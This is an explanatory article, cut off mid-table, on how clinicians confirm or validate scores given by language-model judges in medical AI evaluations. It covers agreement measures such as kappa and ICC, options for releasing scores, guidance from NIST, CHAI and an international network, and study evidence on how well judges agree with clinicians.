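# Human confirmation of automated scores in clinical AI evaluation

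## What an automated clinical score is and what confirming it means

Developers and hospitals evaluate a medical AI system by collecting and grading its outputs, such as replies to patients or summaries of a record. Clinicians used to do the grading, but increasingly a second language model does it, reading each output alongside written scoring instructions and returning a grade. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the grading model is the judge. Expert grading is slow and expensive, and a system that talks to thousands of patients produces more text than a panel of physicians can read. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

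Automated judges make mistakes, and people act on their scores when they choose a model or leave a faulty one in service. Human confirmation is one safeguard. A person reviews an individual score and accepts or changes it, ideally before anyone relies on it.

### From one question to a total

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions about procedures and recovery. Suppose one of those patients asks when to restart a blood thinner, and the assistant replies. That exchange is an item, meaning one output that needs a score. The judge receives it with the type of operation and excerpts from the clinic's approved guidance, then applies a rubric, the written set of criteria and scoring rules. This rubric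 is a decision tree that starts with whether the question falls within the assistant's remit. If it does, the judge checks whether the reply is accurate, relevant and safe. If it doesn't, the judge checks whether the assistant declined or redirected the patient properly. The judge returns a label with its reasons, any safety concern and a confidence level. For our purposes, the label is either "correct" or "incorrect", and this is the item score.

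Of 1,285 replies, the judge marked 913 correct (71.1%) and the physicians marked 928 correct (72.2%). Although these totals are close, the judge and physicians disagreed on 85 replies. The judge passed 35 that the physicians failed (missed failures) and failed 50 that the physicians passed (false alarms). These errors mostly cancelled, leaving a difference of only 15 in the totals. A hospital can still use the judge's total to estimate roughly how good the assistant is, but if it relies on the judge's individual scores to find and repair bad replies, it will miss 35 of them.

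Other rubrics award points. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) took real questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline and had oncology fellows write a rubric for each. One relative asked how to confirm that a cancer had spread to the liver after a biopsy failed to show it. An answer earns 10 points each for stating that biopsy of the metastatic site is the gold standard, stating that imaging can suggest spread, and recommending a talk with the oncologist. It earns 5 for each of three lesser points and loses 5 if it claims that imaging alone can settle the diagnosis. An answer that met only the three large criteria and also made the imaging claim would score 25 out of a maximum of 45, or 56%. If the judge misread one 10-point criterion, that score would move by 22 percentage points. Average scores over the 282 questions ranged from 46.5% for the weakest of 22 models to 82.3%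 for the strongest.

The points reflect decisions about severity. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests AI agents that search the medical literature, deducts 6 points for a fabricated citation, more than an answer can earn for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. Some rubrics also give partial credit. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), one answer scored 35.71 out of 100 after meeting one of seven criteria, partly meeting three and omitting three.

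A total also depends on which model did the judging. *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded a model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, using a different judge from OpenAI's. The model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's figure on the full set, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset and 6.4 points lower on a third subset. No single correction would make the two judges' scores match, so a total means little unless its publisher names the judge.

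### Three scoring formats

Language model judges work in three formats. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested all three on German hospital documents in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*.

In the most common format, the judge rates one text. It might grade an AI-written radiology summary from 1 to 5 for succinctness. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this format to rate answers to Rwandan community health workers on eleven criteria, including omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of local context. Ratings are detailed, but they take more work to confirm. The person confirming these has eleven numbers to consider, and needs a rule for how far a score must be from their own before they change it.

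A judge can also choose between two texts. Given two discharge summaries for the same hospital stay, it picks the better organised one or, if the rules allow, calls a tie. This suits a developer deciding between two versions of a system. But the result is only relative, so the preferred summary may still be unsafe.

Pass or fail is the format closest to a safety check. The judge reads a section of a letter to a patient and answers whether it contains an error. Missed failures and false alarms are easy to define in this format, but with ratings someone must first set a cut-off, for instance by treating a 1 or 2 on likelihood of harm as a failure. A points rubric like the pancreatic cancer one is a set of weighted pass-or-fail decisions. Pakull and colleagues warn that good results in one format may not carry over to another, so evidence about a judge's ratings is weak support for using that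 judge as a safety check.

### Approval, confirmation and validation

People use "human oversight" for at least three different activities.

Physicians can approve an AI's advice before it reaches a patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), researchers barred a diagnostic chat system from giving individual medical advice and had physicians oversee its consultations afterwards, at times that suited them. A pilot in Utah lets an AI write initial prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first stage is strictly approval, but the physician reviews prescriptions at all three.

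To confirm an automated score, a person opens the item, reads the assistant's reply and decides whether the judge's verdict should stand. The Mayo patient with the blood thinner had the reply long before the judge graded it "correct", and the verdict did not affect that patient's care. Confirmation directly benefits the people who rely on the evaluation, and later patients benefit through them. Holding a score means making sure nobody reports it or acts on it until a person has made that decision.

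To validate a judge, an evaluator compares its scores on a sample of items with clinicians' verdicts, which serve as the reference standard. The comparison helps the evaluator decide how far to trust the judge's other scores. The samples vary widely in size. Zhao and colleagues had two oncology fellows grade 40 questions with 424 criteria in total. One physician checked 200 cases for *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* and found 96.5% concordance. Four clinicians checked the judge on nine answers for *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*.

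The reference standard also has to be built. In the Rwandan study, two clinicians scored each answer separately, then met under a supervising colleague to discuss any ratings more than one point apart. Settling disagreements this way is called adjudication. It did not resolve the disagreements on 18 question-and-answer pairs, so the researchers dropped them. That is understandable, but it probably removed some of the hardest cases from the comparison.

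Validation estimates how often a judge is wrong, but it doesn't identify which scores are wrong. An evaluator may know that a judge catches 90% of bad answers without knowing which of its passing scores are mistaken. Confirmation settles a single score and usually provides no information about the others, unless the confirmed items were drawn at random from a batch. In that case, the results also validate the judge on that batch. Items picked because they looked doubtful can't be used this way directly, since the judge's error rate on them probably differs from its error rate elsewhere.

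### Five release rules

An evaluator with a fresh batch of automated scores has to decide what to publish and when. Five rules span the options.

| Rule | What goes out before review | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything at once | All item scores and the total | Nothing in this batch; trust rests on earlier validation |
| Release as provisional | All scores, with a label saying that they are unconfirmed | Some or all items, after release |
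| Hold selected items | Scores outside the selection | Every item in the selection |
| Hold the total until someone has checked a random sample | No total | The sample, which may then correct the total |
| Hold everything | Nothing | Every item |

After the 40-question validation, Zhao and colleagues released the judge's scores for all 22 models at once, without further confirmation. Gumus released provisional scores on 27 November 2026 and stated that no physician had yet graded an answer. The paper fixes in advance how physicians will grade 52 answers, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the sample so that nobody can later swap an answer without detection. The provisional label was useful even before any physician started grading, because the results changed when a second judge rescored the same answers. When the four agents could find the published review, no two differed enough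 to rank under the original judge, but three pairs did under the second.

Collaco and colleagues propose something close to holding selected items, in which physicians review uncertain or safety-sensitive exchanges and the judge screens the rest. If the held items are worse than average, a percentage computed from the released ones will overstate the system's performance.

Holding the total score until clinicians confirm it requires a sample that reflects the mix of answers in the whole batch. The 52 answers in EvidenceAgentBench would not work as they stand, because Gumus spread the underlying questions evenly over the range of scores, which is sensible for comparing judges with physicians. In the Mayo study, two physicians read each of the 1,285 exchanges. Holding every score would require the same kind of full review, so the automated judge would save clinicians no reading.

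An evaluator can combine rules, for example by publishing a provisional total while holding every item score that bears on a possible overdose.

### Measures of agreement

Evaluators usually justify their choice of rule with a figure for how well the judge agrees with clinicians. The meaning of an agreement figure depends first on whose verdicts are being compared. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out that four judges could agree with one another and all be wrong by a human standard.

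Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the clinicians give the same verdict. In the Mayo study it was 1,200 out of 1,285, or 93.4%.

Sensitivity and specificity split that figure by what the clinicians decided. If the aim is to detect failures, sensitivity is the share of clinician-failed items that the judge also fails, and specificity is the share of clinician-passed items that it also passes. The two swap if the aim is to detect passes, so published figures need to be read with their target in mind. Collaco and colleagues set out to detect "correct" replies, so they report the share of bad replies that their judge caught (322 out of 357, or 90.2%) as specificity.

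Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Mayo physicians passed 72.2% of replies and the judge passed 71.1%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 59.4% of replies. They actually agreed on 93.4%, so kappa is (93.4 − 59.4) / (100 − 59.4), or 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

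For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. Roughly, it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) gives the version for absolute agreement, with k raters and n items:

ICC = (M_items − M_error) / (M_items + (k − 1) × M_error + k × (M_raters − M_error) / n)

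Each M is a mean square, which measures the variation from the source named in its subscript. Suppose a clinician rates three summaries 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary correlation would be 1. Here M_items is 2, M_raters is 1.5 and M_error is 0, which gives 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the clinician, but the result is below 1 because the judge rates each summary one point higher.

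Both kappa and the intraclass correlation can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same label. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on whether the follow-up was appropriate in 83% to 100% of consultations, yet the intraclass correlation was 0.33. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, kappa on one criterion was −0.11 although the raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

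Raw agreement has a worse problem for safety work. Suppose two judges score 1,000 answers, 40 of which clinicians would find unsafe.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers failed (of 40) | 10 | 36 |
| Unsafe answers passed (missed failures) | 30 | 4 |
| Safe answers passed (of 960) | 940 | 912 |
| Safe answers failed (false alarms) | 20 | 48 |
| Percent agreement | 95.0% | 94.8% |
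| Sensitivity to unsafe answers | 25% | 90% |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Judge A has the higher agreement but misses three quarters of the unsafe answers. Passing every answer would give 96% agreement, higher than either judge. Kappa does separate A from B, but it also depends on the proportion of answers that are unsafe. If half the batch were unsafe and B's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, B's kappa would be 0.85. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a judge for reasons like this. It favors the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 61% for A and 92.5% for B.

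Pakull and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had judges look for errors in letters to cancer patients. Median agreement was about 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more stable when one label dominates. Yet individual judges caught from 13% to 90% of the harmful errors. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest agreement because it also raised many false alarms.

Small validation samples make this hard to notice. If 4% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about eight of them, too few to tell a fairly good detector from a mediocre one.

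Human confirmation does not automatically correct a judge's errors. Judge A rates 97% of the answers as safe, when the true figure is 96%. Suppose a clinician then reviews only the 30 answers that A failed, which seems the natural place to look. The clinician correctly overturns the 20 false alarms but never sees the 30 unsafe answers that A passed. The reported share of safe answers rises to 99%, further from the true figure than before the review.

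## What evaluation guidance asks for

Current guidance on automated evaluation mostly asks evaluators to validate the automated judge on a sample. Some health guidance also asks people to review particular items, such as a clinical note that leaves out something important. None of the provisions described below requires an evaluator to withhold a score until a person confirms it. The strict rules on human approval in health guidance cover what the AI writes for patients and medical records, not the scores it receives.

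### The International Network's best practice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside organisations that test AI models. The network consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The guide's advice is not legally binding.

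The Network tells evaluators to validate any automated judge they use against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this "one of the most important procedural differences" between automated and human grading. It also suggests "periodic human review", with automated scoring as a baseline or screening tool. Evaluators can also choose to use several judges, measure how well they agree, or apply prediction-powered inference, which corrects a total using a sample that people have checked.

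The guide defines automated evaluation as scoring without direct human judgement of individual items. An evaluation in which clinicians confirmed every score would not meet this definition. The guide covers how to manage when nobody reads most of the items, so it is unsurprising that it has no rule about holding scores for confirmation.

The Network also asks evaluators to decide separately whether to automate grading, because automation favours qualities that a machine can score easily. An automated judge can check whether a discharge letter lists every drug more easily than whether a frail patient living alone could follow it. An evaluator who automates first may report the drug check as though it measured the letter's quality.

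The Network also tells evaluators to use separate data for adjusting their procedure and for producing the final results. It counts scoring as part of the procedure, so the advice applies to automated judges. If an evaluator keeps rewriting a judge's instructions until its verdicts match those of clinicians on 100 answers, that match no longer shows how the judge will do on other answers. To test that, the evaluator needs clinician verdicts on new answers.

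Evaluators should also keep the judge's logs, along with the model version, prompts and scoring settings. Without these, a clinician who later doubts a score can't check the judge's input or what led to the score.

The guide's scope limits how useful it is to a hospital. The Network excludes "expert capability assessment", meaning tests of whether an AI can do specialised work at a professional level, when judging the work takes expertise in the field. Much clinical evaluation is of this kind. The guide also excludes the interpretation of results, and most of its advice concerns tests of capability. It calls for "human judgements" without specifying whose. A hospital can use the method, but it has to work out for itself that the humans should be clinicians, and choose which ones.

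### NIST's drafts

The Network based its guide partly on a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, released it on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, with comments due by 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI.

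AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The Network's guide links to the January version, and NIST's list of announcements in early December 2026 shows no final version. That list is weak evidence, because it doesn't clearly show the January draft either.

NIST's draft has three parts, on choosing what to measure, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources. In medicine, the shortage of clinicians' time also makes it hard to check the automated judge.

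Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on tests of 14 AI models, including tests on a customer service benchmark that had grading errors. When a model was confident and right but the benchmark marked it wrong, the model looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost every model improved on measures of whether it could tell when it was likely to fail. They concluded that grading errors can distort such measures more than they distort accuracy.

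The same could happen with a clinical judge. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, getting all 80 it is confident about right and all 20 it is unsure about wrong. The judge mistakenly fails five of the confident answers and passes five of the unsure ones. Measured accuracy is still 80%, but the AI appears to have made five confident mistakes. This would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether the AI can recognise its own limits.

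NIST published a second, broader draft in August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The method covers many kinds of AI, and each organisation chooses its own measurements.

### Health guidance from CHAI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, clinicians and developers to write guidance by consensus. In July 2026 it announced two testing frameworks, two weeks apart. The first is for ambient AI, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note (CHAI, 2026). The second is for agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with some independence (CHAI, 2026). Both are voluntary, and CHAI encourages organisations to adapt them. It describes their numerical benchmarks as reference points, not universal pass marks.

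CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for ambient AI has the firmest rule on human review. A clinician should review and sign every AI-written note before it becomes final, and the benchmark for compliance is 100%. By signing, the clinician approves the note as clinical work but doesn't confirm any score that a judge gave it.

The framework relies on human reviewers for several evaluation measures. Clinicians rate the completeness and correctness of AI summaries without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. Professional reviewers identify errors that could affect care. These assessments don't need human confirmation because people made them.

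CHAI's measure of context that an AI leaves out of a note, such as a patient's worries or living situation, comes close to a rule for reviewing selected items. CHAI advises that people review every omission classified as important clinically or to the relationship with the patient. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but if software classifies a serious omission as trivial, no reviewer will see it.

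CHAI's agentic framework gives automated judges a larger role. It cites a study, for checking whether an agent keeps to its goals and plan, in which LLM judges identified 95% of human-marked errors and located 86% of them. CHAI does not report a pass mark from the study. The study used public and business settings, so a hospital would still need to test such a judge on clinical tasks.

The same framework cites an AI checker that looked for objective mistakes in published AI research. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, or 83.2%. Acting on the flags alone would have led to 53 false accusations. The 83.2% doesn't account for mistakes the checker missed.

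CHAI's agentic work group acknowledged that there is no accepted gold standard for evaluating agents. Its separate best practice guide requires an identified person to attest to an agent's output before it enters the health record. The testing framework separates three reasons for human involvement, which CHAI wants organisations to report separately: a policy requires it, the agent escalates a risky or uncertain case, or a person has to rescue a failed task. An evaluator could do the same for human review of scores, since a clinician who changes a score during a routine check provides different evidence from one who was called in because the automated judge's score was uncertain.

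#### When a benchmark depends on confirmation

CHAI's framework for health advice chatbots sets a benchmark of fewer than 0.01% of conversations flagged as unsafe. The flags may come from software or human reviewers, and they can trigger a review. The benchmark does not require a human to confirm the flags, although the result can depend on whether one does.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, all of them safe. An automated detector that wrongly flags one safe conversation in 200 would produce about 50 flags, and the chatbot would miss the benchmark by a wide margin. A detector that flagged nothing would let any chatbot meet the benchmark. The rate is meaningful only if people confirm the flags before calculating it and also look for unsafe conversations that the detector missed.

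That second job requires a very large sample when the rate is so low. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations, and find none unsafe, to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.01%. Few organisations could have clinicians read that many. An evaluator who claims to meet this benchmark is therefore relying heavily on the detector, and should report how often it misses unsafe conversations.

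Another CHAI framework suggests using an LLM judge for a narrower task. The judge breaks a reference summary into separate claims, then checks which of them appear in the AI's summary. If the reference contains 20 claims and the judge finds 17, completeness is 85%. A reviewer can confirm this score more easily than an overall rating, because they can look for the three missing claims. But the score is reliable only if the reference summary is right and the judge extracted its claims correctly.

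The published guidance compares as follows.

| Guidance | Status | Human check on AI output in use | Human check on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | July 2026, advisory | Outside its subject | Validation on a representative sample, with periodic review suggested |
| CHAI, ambient AI | July 2026, voluntary | Clinician signs every note | Clinicians rate summaries and people review important omissions of context |
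| CHAI, agentic AI | July 2026, voluntary | A person attests to output before it enters the record | Varies by measure, and LLM judges may check adherence to a plan |
| CHAI, health advice chatbots | Voluntary | Uncertain replies lead to a clarifying question or a handover | Software or people flag unsafe conversations, and flags can trigger review |

Two earlier documents address related topics. QUEST (2024) is a framework for human raters of medical language models, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is guidance on reporting studies of these models. Reporting guidance can lead researchers to disclose how they produced a score, but disclosure does not require them to wait for a clinician to confirm it.

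An evaluator should separately read the legally binding human oversight rules that apply to the product, whether from the US Food and Drug Administration, the UK's medicines regulator or the EU's AI Act, and find out when each takes effect. The evaluator should also check whether each rule covers the AI's use in care, the evidence submitted about its performance, or both. For instance, a rule that a doctor must be able to override an AI's advice would not by itself require anyone to confirm the AI's evaluation scores.

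### What the evaluator still has to decide

An evaluator could follow the Network's advice and still rely on a bad judge. Judge A in the previous section agreed with clinicians on 95% of answers but caught only a quarter of the unsafe ones. The Network asks evaluators to compare a judge with people but sets no minimum result, so someone who reported only the 95% could say they had validated Judge A. The evaluator has to choose a measure that would reveal the missed unsafe answers, and set a minimum for it before seeing the result.

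The sample size is also up to the evaluator. Suppose clinicians grade 100 answers and find ten unsafe, and the judge flagged nine of those ten. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with only ten unsafe answers the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%.

The Network's guide doesn't set an interval for "periodic" review. A fixed schedule is probably the wrong basis for review, because a judge's reliability can change suddenly when its developer updates or withdraws the model. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, encountered this risk when it used a judge to evaluate AI housing recommendations. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls for documented plans for replacing a judge. A clinical evaluator would also need to validate the replacement, since the old judge's results are little evidence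 of the new one's reliability.

The evaluator also has to decide who may release a score, how to label it until then, and what happens to a published total if reviewers later change the scores behind it. Preregistration, which the Network describes as best practice, is a useful way to handle these choices. Evaluators write down and approve their plans before they start work on the model they will test. A review plan fixed at that stage is harder to relax when the scores look good and a launch date is close.

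### Should guidance require more?

NFHA and 17 other organisations want NIST to go further and set higher standards where AI affects housing, healthcare and other high-stakes matters, including documented human oversight and monitoring after deployment. They also want evaluations there to include human review as well as automated benchmarks. They do not ask evaluators to hold every score until a human confirms it.

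Their main evidence comes from NFHA's own test of whether language models steered homebuyers by race. NFHA scored the results automatically, but people who audited the raw data found that the scoring had missed invented content and faults in the prompt template. A template fault can affect every item in a batch. For example, if the template leaves a patient's allergies out of each question, a judge given only the shortened question may pass many answers that a clinician with the full record would fail.

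This is a good reason to require people to read some of the raw material. It is a weaker reason to confirm every score, because an audit of a modest sample would probably reveal a fault that affects the whole batch. NFHA doesn't report how many failures its auditors found, so readers can't tell from the letter how much human reading would have been enough.

*Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, by Kocaman, proposes replacing judges with physicians who don't know which model wrote each answer. One reason is self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour text from itself or similar models. Kocaman works for John Snow Labs, which develops medical language models, and so has a commercial interest in how people compare them. The concern is still reasonable, because if a hospital compares two assistants and one is built on the same model as the judge, the judge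 could favour it on thousands of answers. Clinicians could detect this by grading a sample from each assistant and checking whether the judge inflates one assistant's scores more than the other's. They would not need to confirm every score unless they found a bias they couldn't correct.

Incentives are a stronger argument for a strict rule. A developer that evaluates its own product can choose a small sample, report the most flattering measure of agreement and publish before anyone objects. Voluntary guidance does little to prevent this. A strict rule would at least make the developer show a clinician the evidence for some scores before publishing them, though the clinician would need enough independence to reject it.

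Shah (2026), of the health records company Canvas Medical, argues that methods requiring expert review of each score are too slow and expensive for safe, iterative deployment. Shah proposes that clinicians instead write a rubric for each case, so that developers can test each new version without calling the clinicians back. This works only if the automated judge applies the rubric properly, so the method still needs validation.

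Holding every score until a clinician confirms it could also make evaluations less able to find rare dangers. Suppose clinicians have time to read 500 answers, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. The evaluation can then include only 500 answers, and there is about a 61% chance that none of them is dangerous. Now suppose an automated judge first screens 10,000 answers, catching 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 509 answers, about nine of them dangerous, so clinicians would probably see nine dangerous answers instead of none or one for almost the same amount of reading.

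That calculation depends on how many dangerous answers the judge catches. If it caught only 10%, the clinicians would see, on average, one of the ten and might wrongly conclude that the system was nearly safe. The argument for leaving most scores unconfirmed is therefore only as strong as the evidence about the failures the judge misses.

Delay is also riskier for some scores than for others. Waiting for a clinician to confirm a score before relying on it can prevent harm if the judge has passed an unsafe medication reply. But if the judge has correctly failed the reply, the assistant may give the same advice to more patients while the hospital waits to act. A strict rule would need to let the hospital pause the assistant on an unconfirmed warning, even while excluding the score from any published total.

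## How closely judges match clinicians

Automated judges' ratings are close to clinicians' when the criteria are narrow and someone has defined in advance what a good answer contains. They often differ on broader ratings of quality, sometimes by enough to change which system scores higher.

Li and colleagues gathered agreement figures from healthcare studies that compared a judge with human experts. Across 13 studies, judges and experts gave the same verdict on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. The choice of reference standard alone can change such figures substantially. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

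### Evidence of close agreement

The most favourable result comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a separate set for each conversation. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know about insulin. The criteria for a reply include explaining how to monitor her safety and addressing her fear, and they carry points, as in PanCanBench. The judge considers one criterion at a time and decides only whether the reply meets it.

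HealthBench checks a judge by comparing its verdicts of "met" or "not met" with the majority view of physicians on more than 60,000 examples. It measures agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for each verdict is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that match the physicians' majority view, and R is the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the judge also gives. If physicians thought replies met 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 90% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.47.

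Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, was equivalent to physicians on all 34 criteria tested. These appear to be the 34 HealthBench criteria on which physicians agreed strongly. Using them gives a clear standard for comparison but leaves out the questions on which physicians disagree.

Good agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee a stable total score. Inspect Evals tested three small models as judges, found no statistically significant difference between them on the physician check, and kept one it calls outdated. With that judge, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20% on the consensus criteria, against 8% in OpenAI's own results. Models from Google and Anthropic had similar increases. The rerun covered only 250 conversations, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The change of judge is one plausible cause.

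*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on AI-written summaries of patients' earlier visits. Seven physicians had rated 200 summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The researchers used 160 summaries to develop the judges and kept 40 for the test. They ran each judge seven times and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an intraclass correlation of 0.818. Replacing a physician with o3-mini did not significantly change the panel's reliability. On a second task, summarising patients' active problems from another set of records, o3-mini's correlation was 0.710.

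The 0.818 needs careful reading, because the researchers used a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences:

ICC = (M_items − M_error) / M_items

A judge that rated every summary exactly one point above the clinician would still get a perfect 1 by this formula. That matters because o3-mini typically matched the physicians or scored one point higher. The formula also measures the reliability of the two sets of scores averaged together, which is higher than that of one set alone. The version for single scores would give about 0.69 instead of 0.818.

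MedHELM, a collection of 37 medical tests, grades open-ended answers with a jury of three judges, combining their scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs from two of the tests. The jury's intraclass correlation with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. But BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference text, reached 0.44, even though it cannot assess medical accuracy. Exceeding the clinicians' figure is therefore weak evidence that the jury can assess medical accuracy.

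#### A jury in place of expert panels

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for replacing expert panels. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals and agreed on their own diagnoses. They then scored 330 other diagnoses of these patients, 300 from AI models and 30 from ward doctors, for the diagnosis itself, the alternatives considered, the reasoning and patient safety. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same 330 diagnoses, using the panels' diagnoses and reasoning as an answer key.

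The jury scored too low, with its judges averaging 2.5 to 3.3 on the four scales while human panels averaged 3.0 to 3.7. But it ranked the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels, so the researchers could correct its scores with isotonic regression. This method replaces each judge score with the average panel score for the diagnoses that received it, while ensuring that a higher judge score never leads to a lower corrected one. For example, if the diagnoses that a judge scored 2, 3 and 4 had average panel scores of 2.8, 2.6 and 4.1, the first two averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. If the two groups are the same size, both averages become 2.7. The correction removes a consistent bias, but it can't separate two diagnoses that a judge scored the same.

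After correction, the jury came at least as close to the original panels as a second set of human panels did. It also ranked eight diagnosing systems in nearly the same order as the panels did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 (1 means identical rankings). Rouillard and colleagues conclude that a calibrated jury is a reliable proxy for expert clinicians in benchmarking.

Their comparison with humans is limited, though, because the second panels scored only 30 diagnoses. Of those that the original panels considered dangerous, the second panels rated 16.7% at least three points safer than the original panels had, against 4.2% for the jury. The published list of these errors implies that the second panels made at most two.

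The answer key also limits where the result applies. A patient's new question doesn't come with a specialist's answer, and in this study specialists had to diagnose every case before the jury could score anything. The method therefore saves specialists the most work when an evaluator compares many systems on the same cases. In this study, the jury used the specialists' answers to score 3,334 diagnoses.

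### Evidence of disagreement

Williams and colleagues tested judges on a task that depends more on local knowledge. Five judges rated answers to Rwandan community health workers on eleven criteria, and the researchers compared their ratings with scores that six clinicians had agreed on through discussion. A judge counted as equivalent on a criterion only if the researchers could be 95% sure that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average, a margin they set beforehand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four criteria. MedGemma, Google's medical model, met it on three, and the open model GPT-OSS on none.

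Even those four results concern averages, in which opposite errors can cancel out, as they did in the Mayo totals. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges.

Some judges leaned strongly one way. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. The best jury, a weighted combination of judges, matched clinicians on only five criteria, and a simple average of all five judges matched them on only one, although combining judges should in theory balance out such tendencies. The researchers chose the best jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores and don't describe testing them separately, so the result of five may overstate the agreement.

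No judge or jury met the margin on potential for demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave every response a perfect score, although local clinicians saw bias in some of them. A hospital that took these scores as evidence of fairness would be relying on judges that had, in effect, not assessed bias.

Most of the judges rewarded length despite instructions not to. Each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 3.38 for Gemini and 2.57 for Claude, compared with 1.20 for the clinicians. GPT-5 rewarded length about as much as the clinicians did. Every judge except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content. With most of these judges, a developer could probably raise a product's scores by making its answers longer but no better.

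When the language changed from English to Kinyarwanda, the gap between MedGemma's average scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 of a point. The gap grew by 0.12 for GPT-5 and only 0.05 for Claude, and it shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The Kinyarwanda sample had just 108 responses, but these differences are large enough to suggest that a judge validated in one language may not work in another.

#### Replacing the experts in Essen

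Pakull and colleagues asked how much would change if a judge replaced the experts. They tested six open-weight models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, on four sets of German documents from a university hospital in Essen. For each scoring format, they then picked a judge that had aligned well with the experts and compared its decisions with the experts'.

| Format | Documents | What changed with the judge | 95% confidence interval |
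|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one text | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 57.2% of rating categories | 48.5% to 64.8% |
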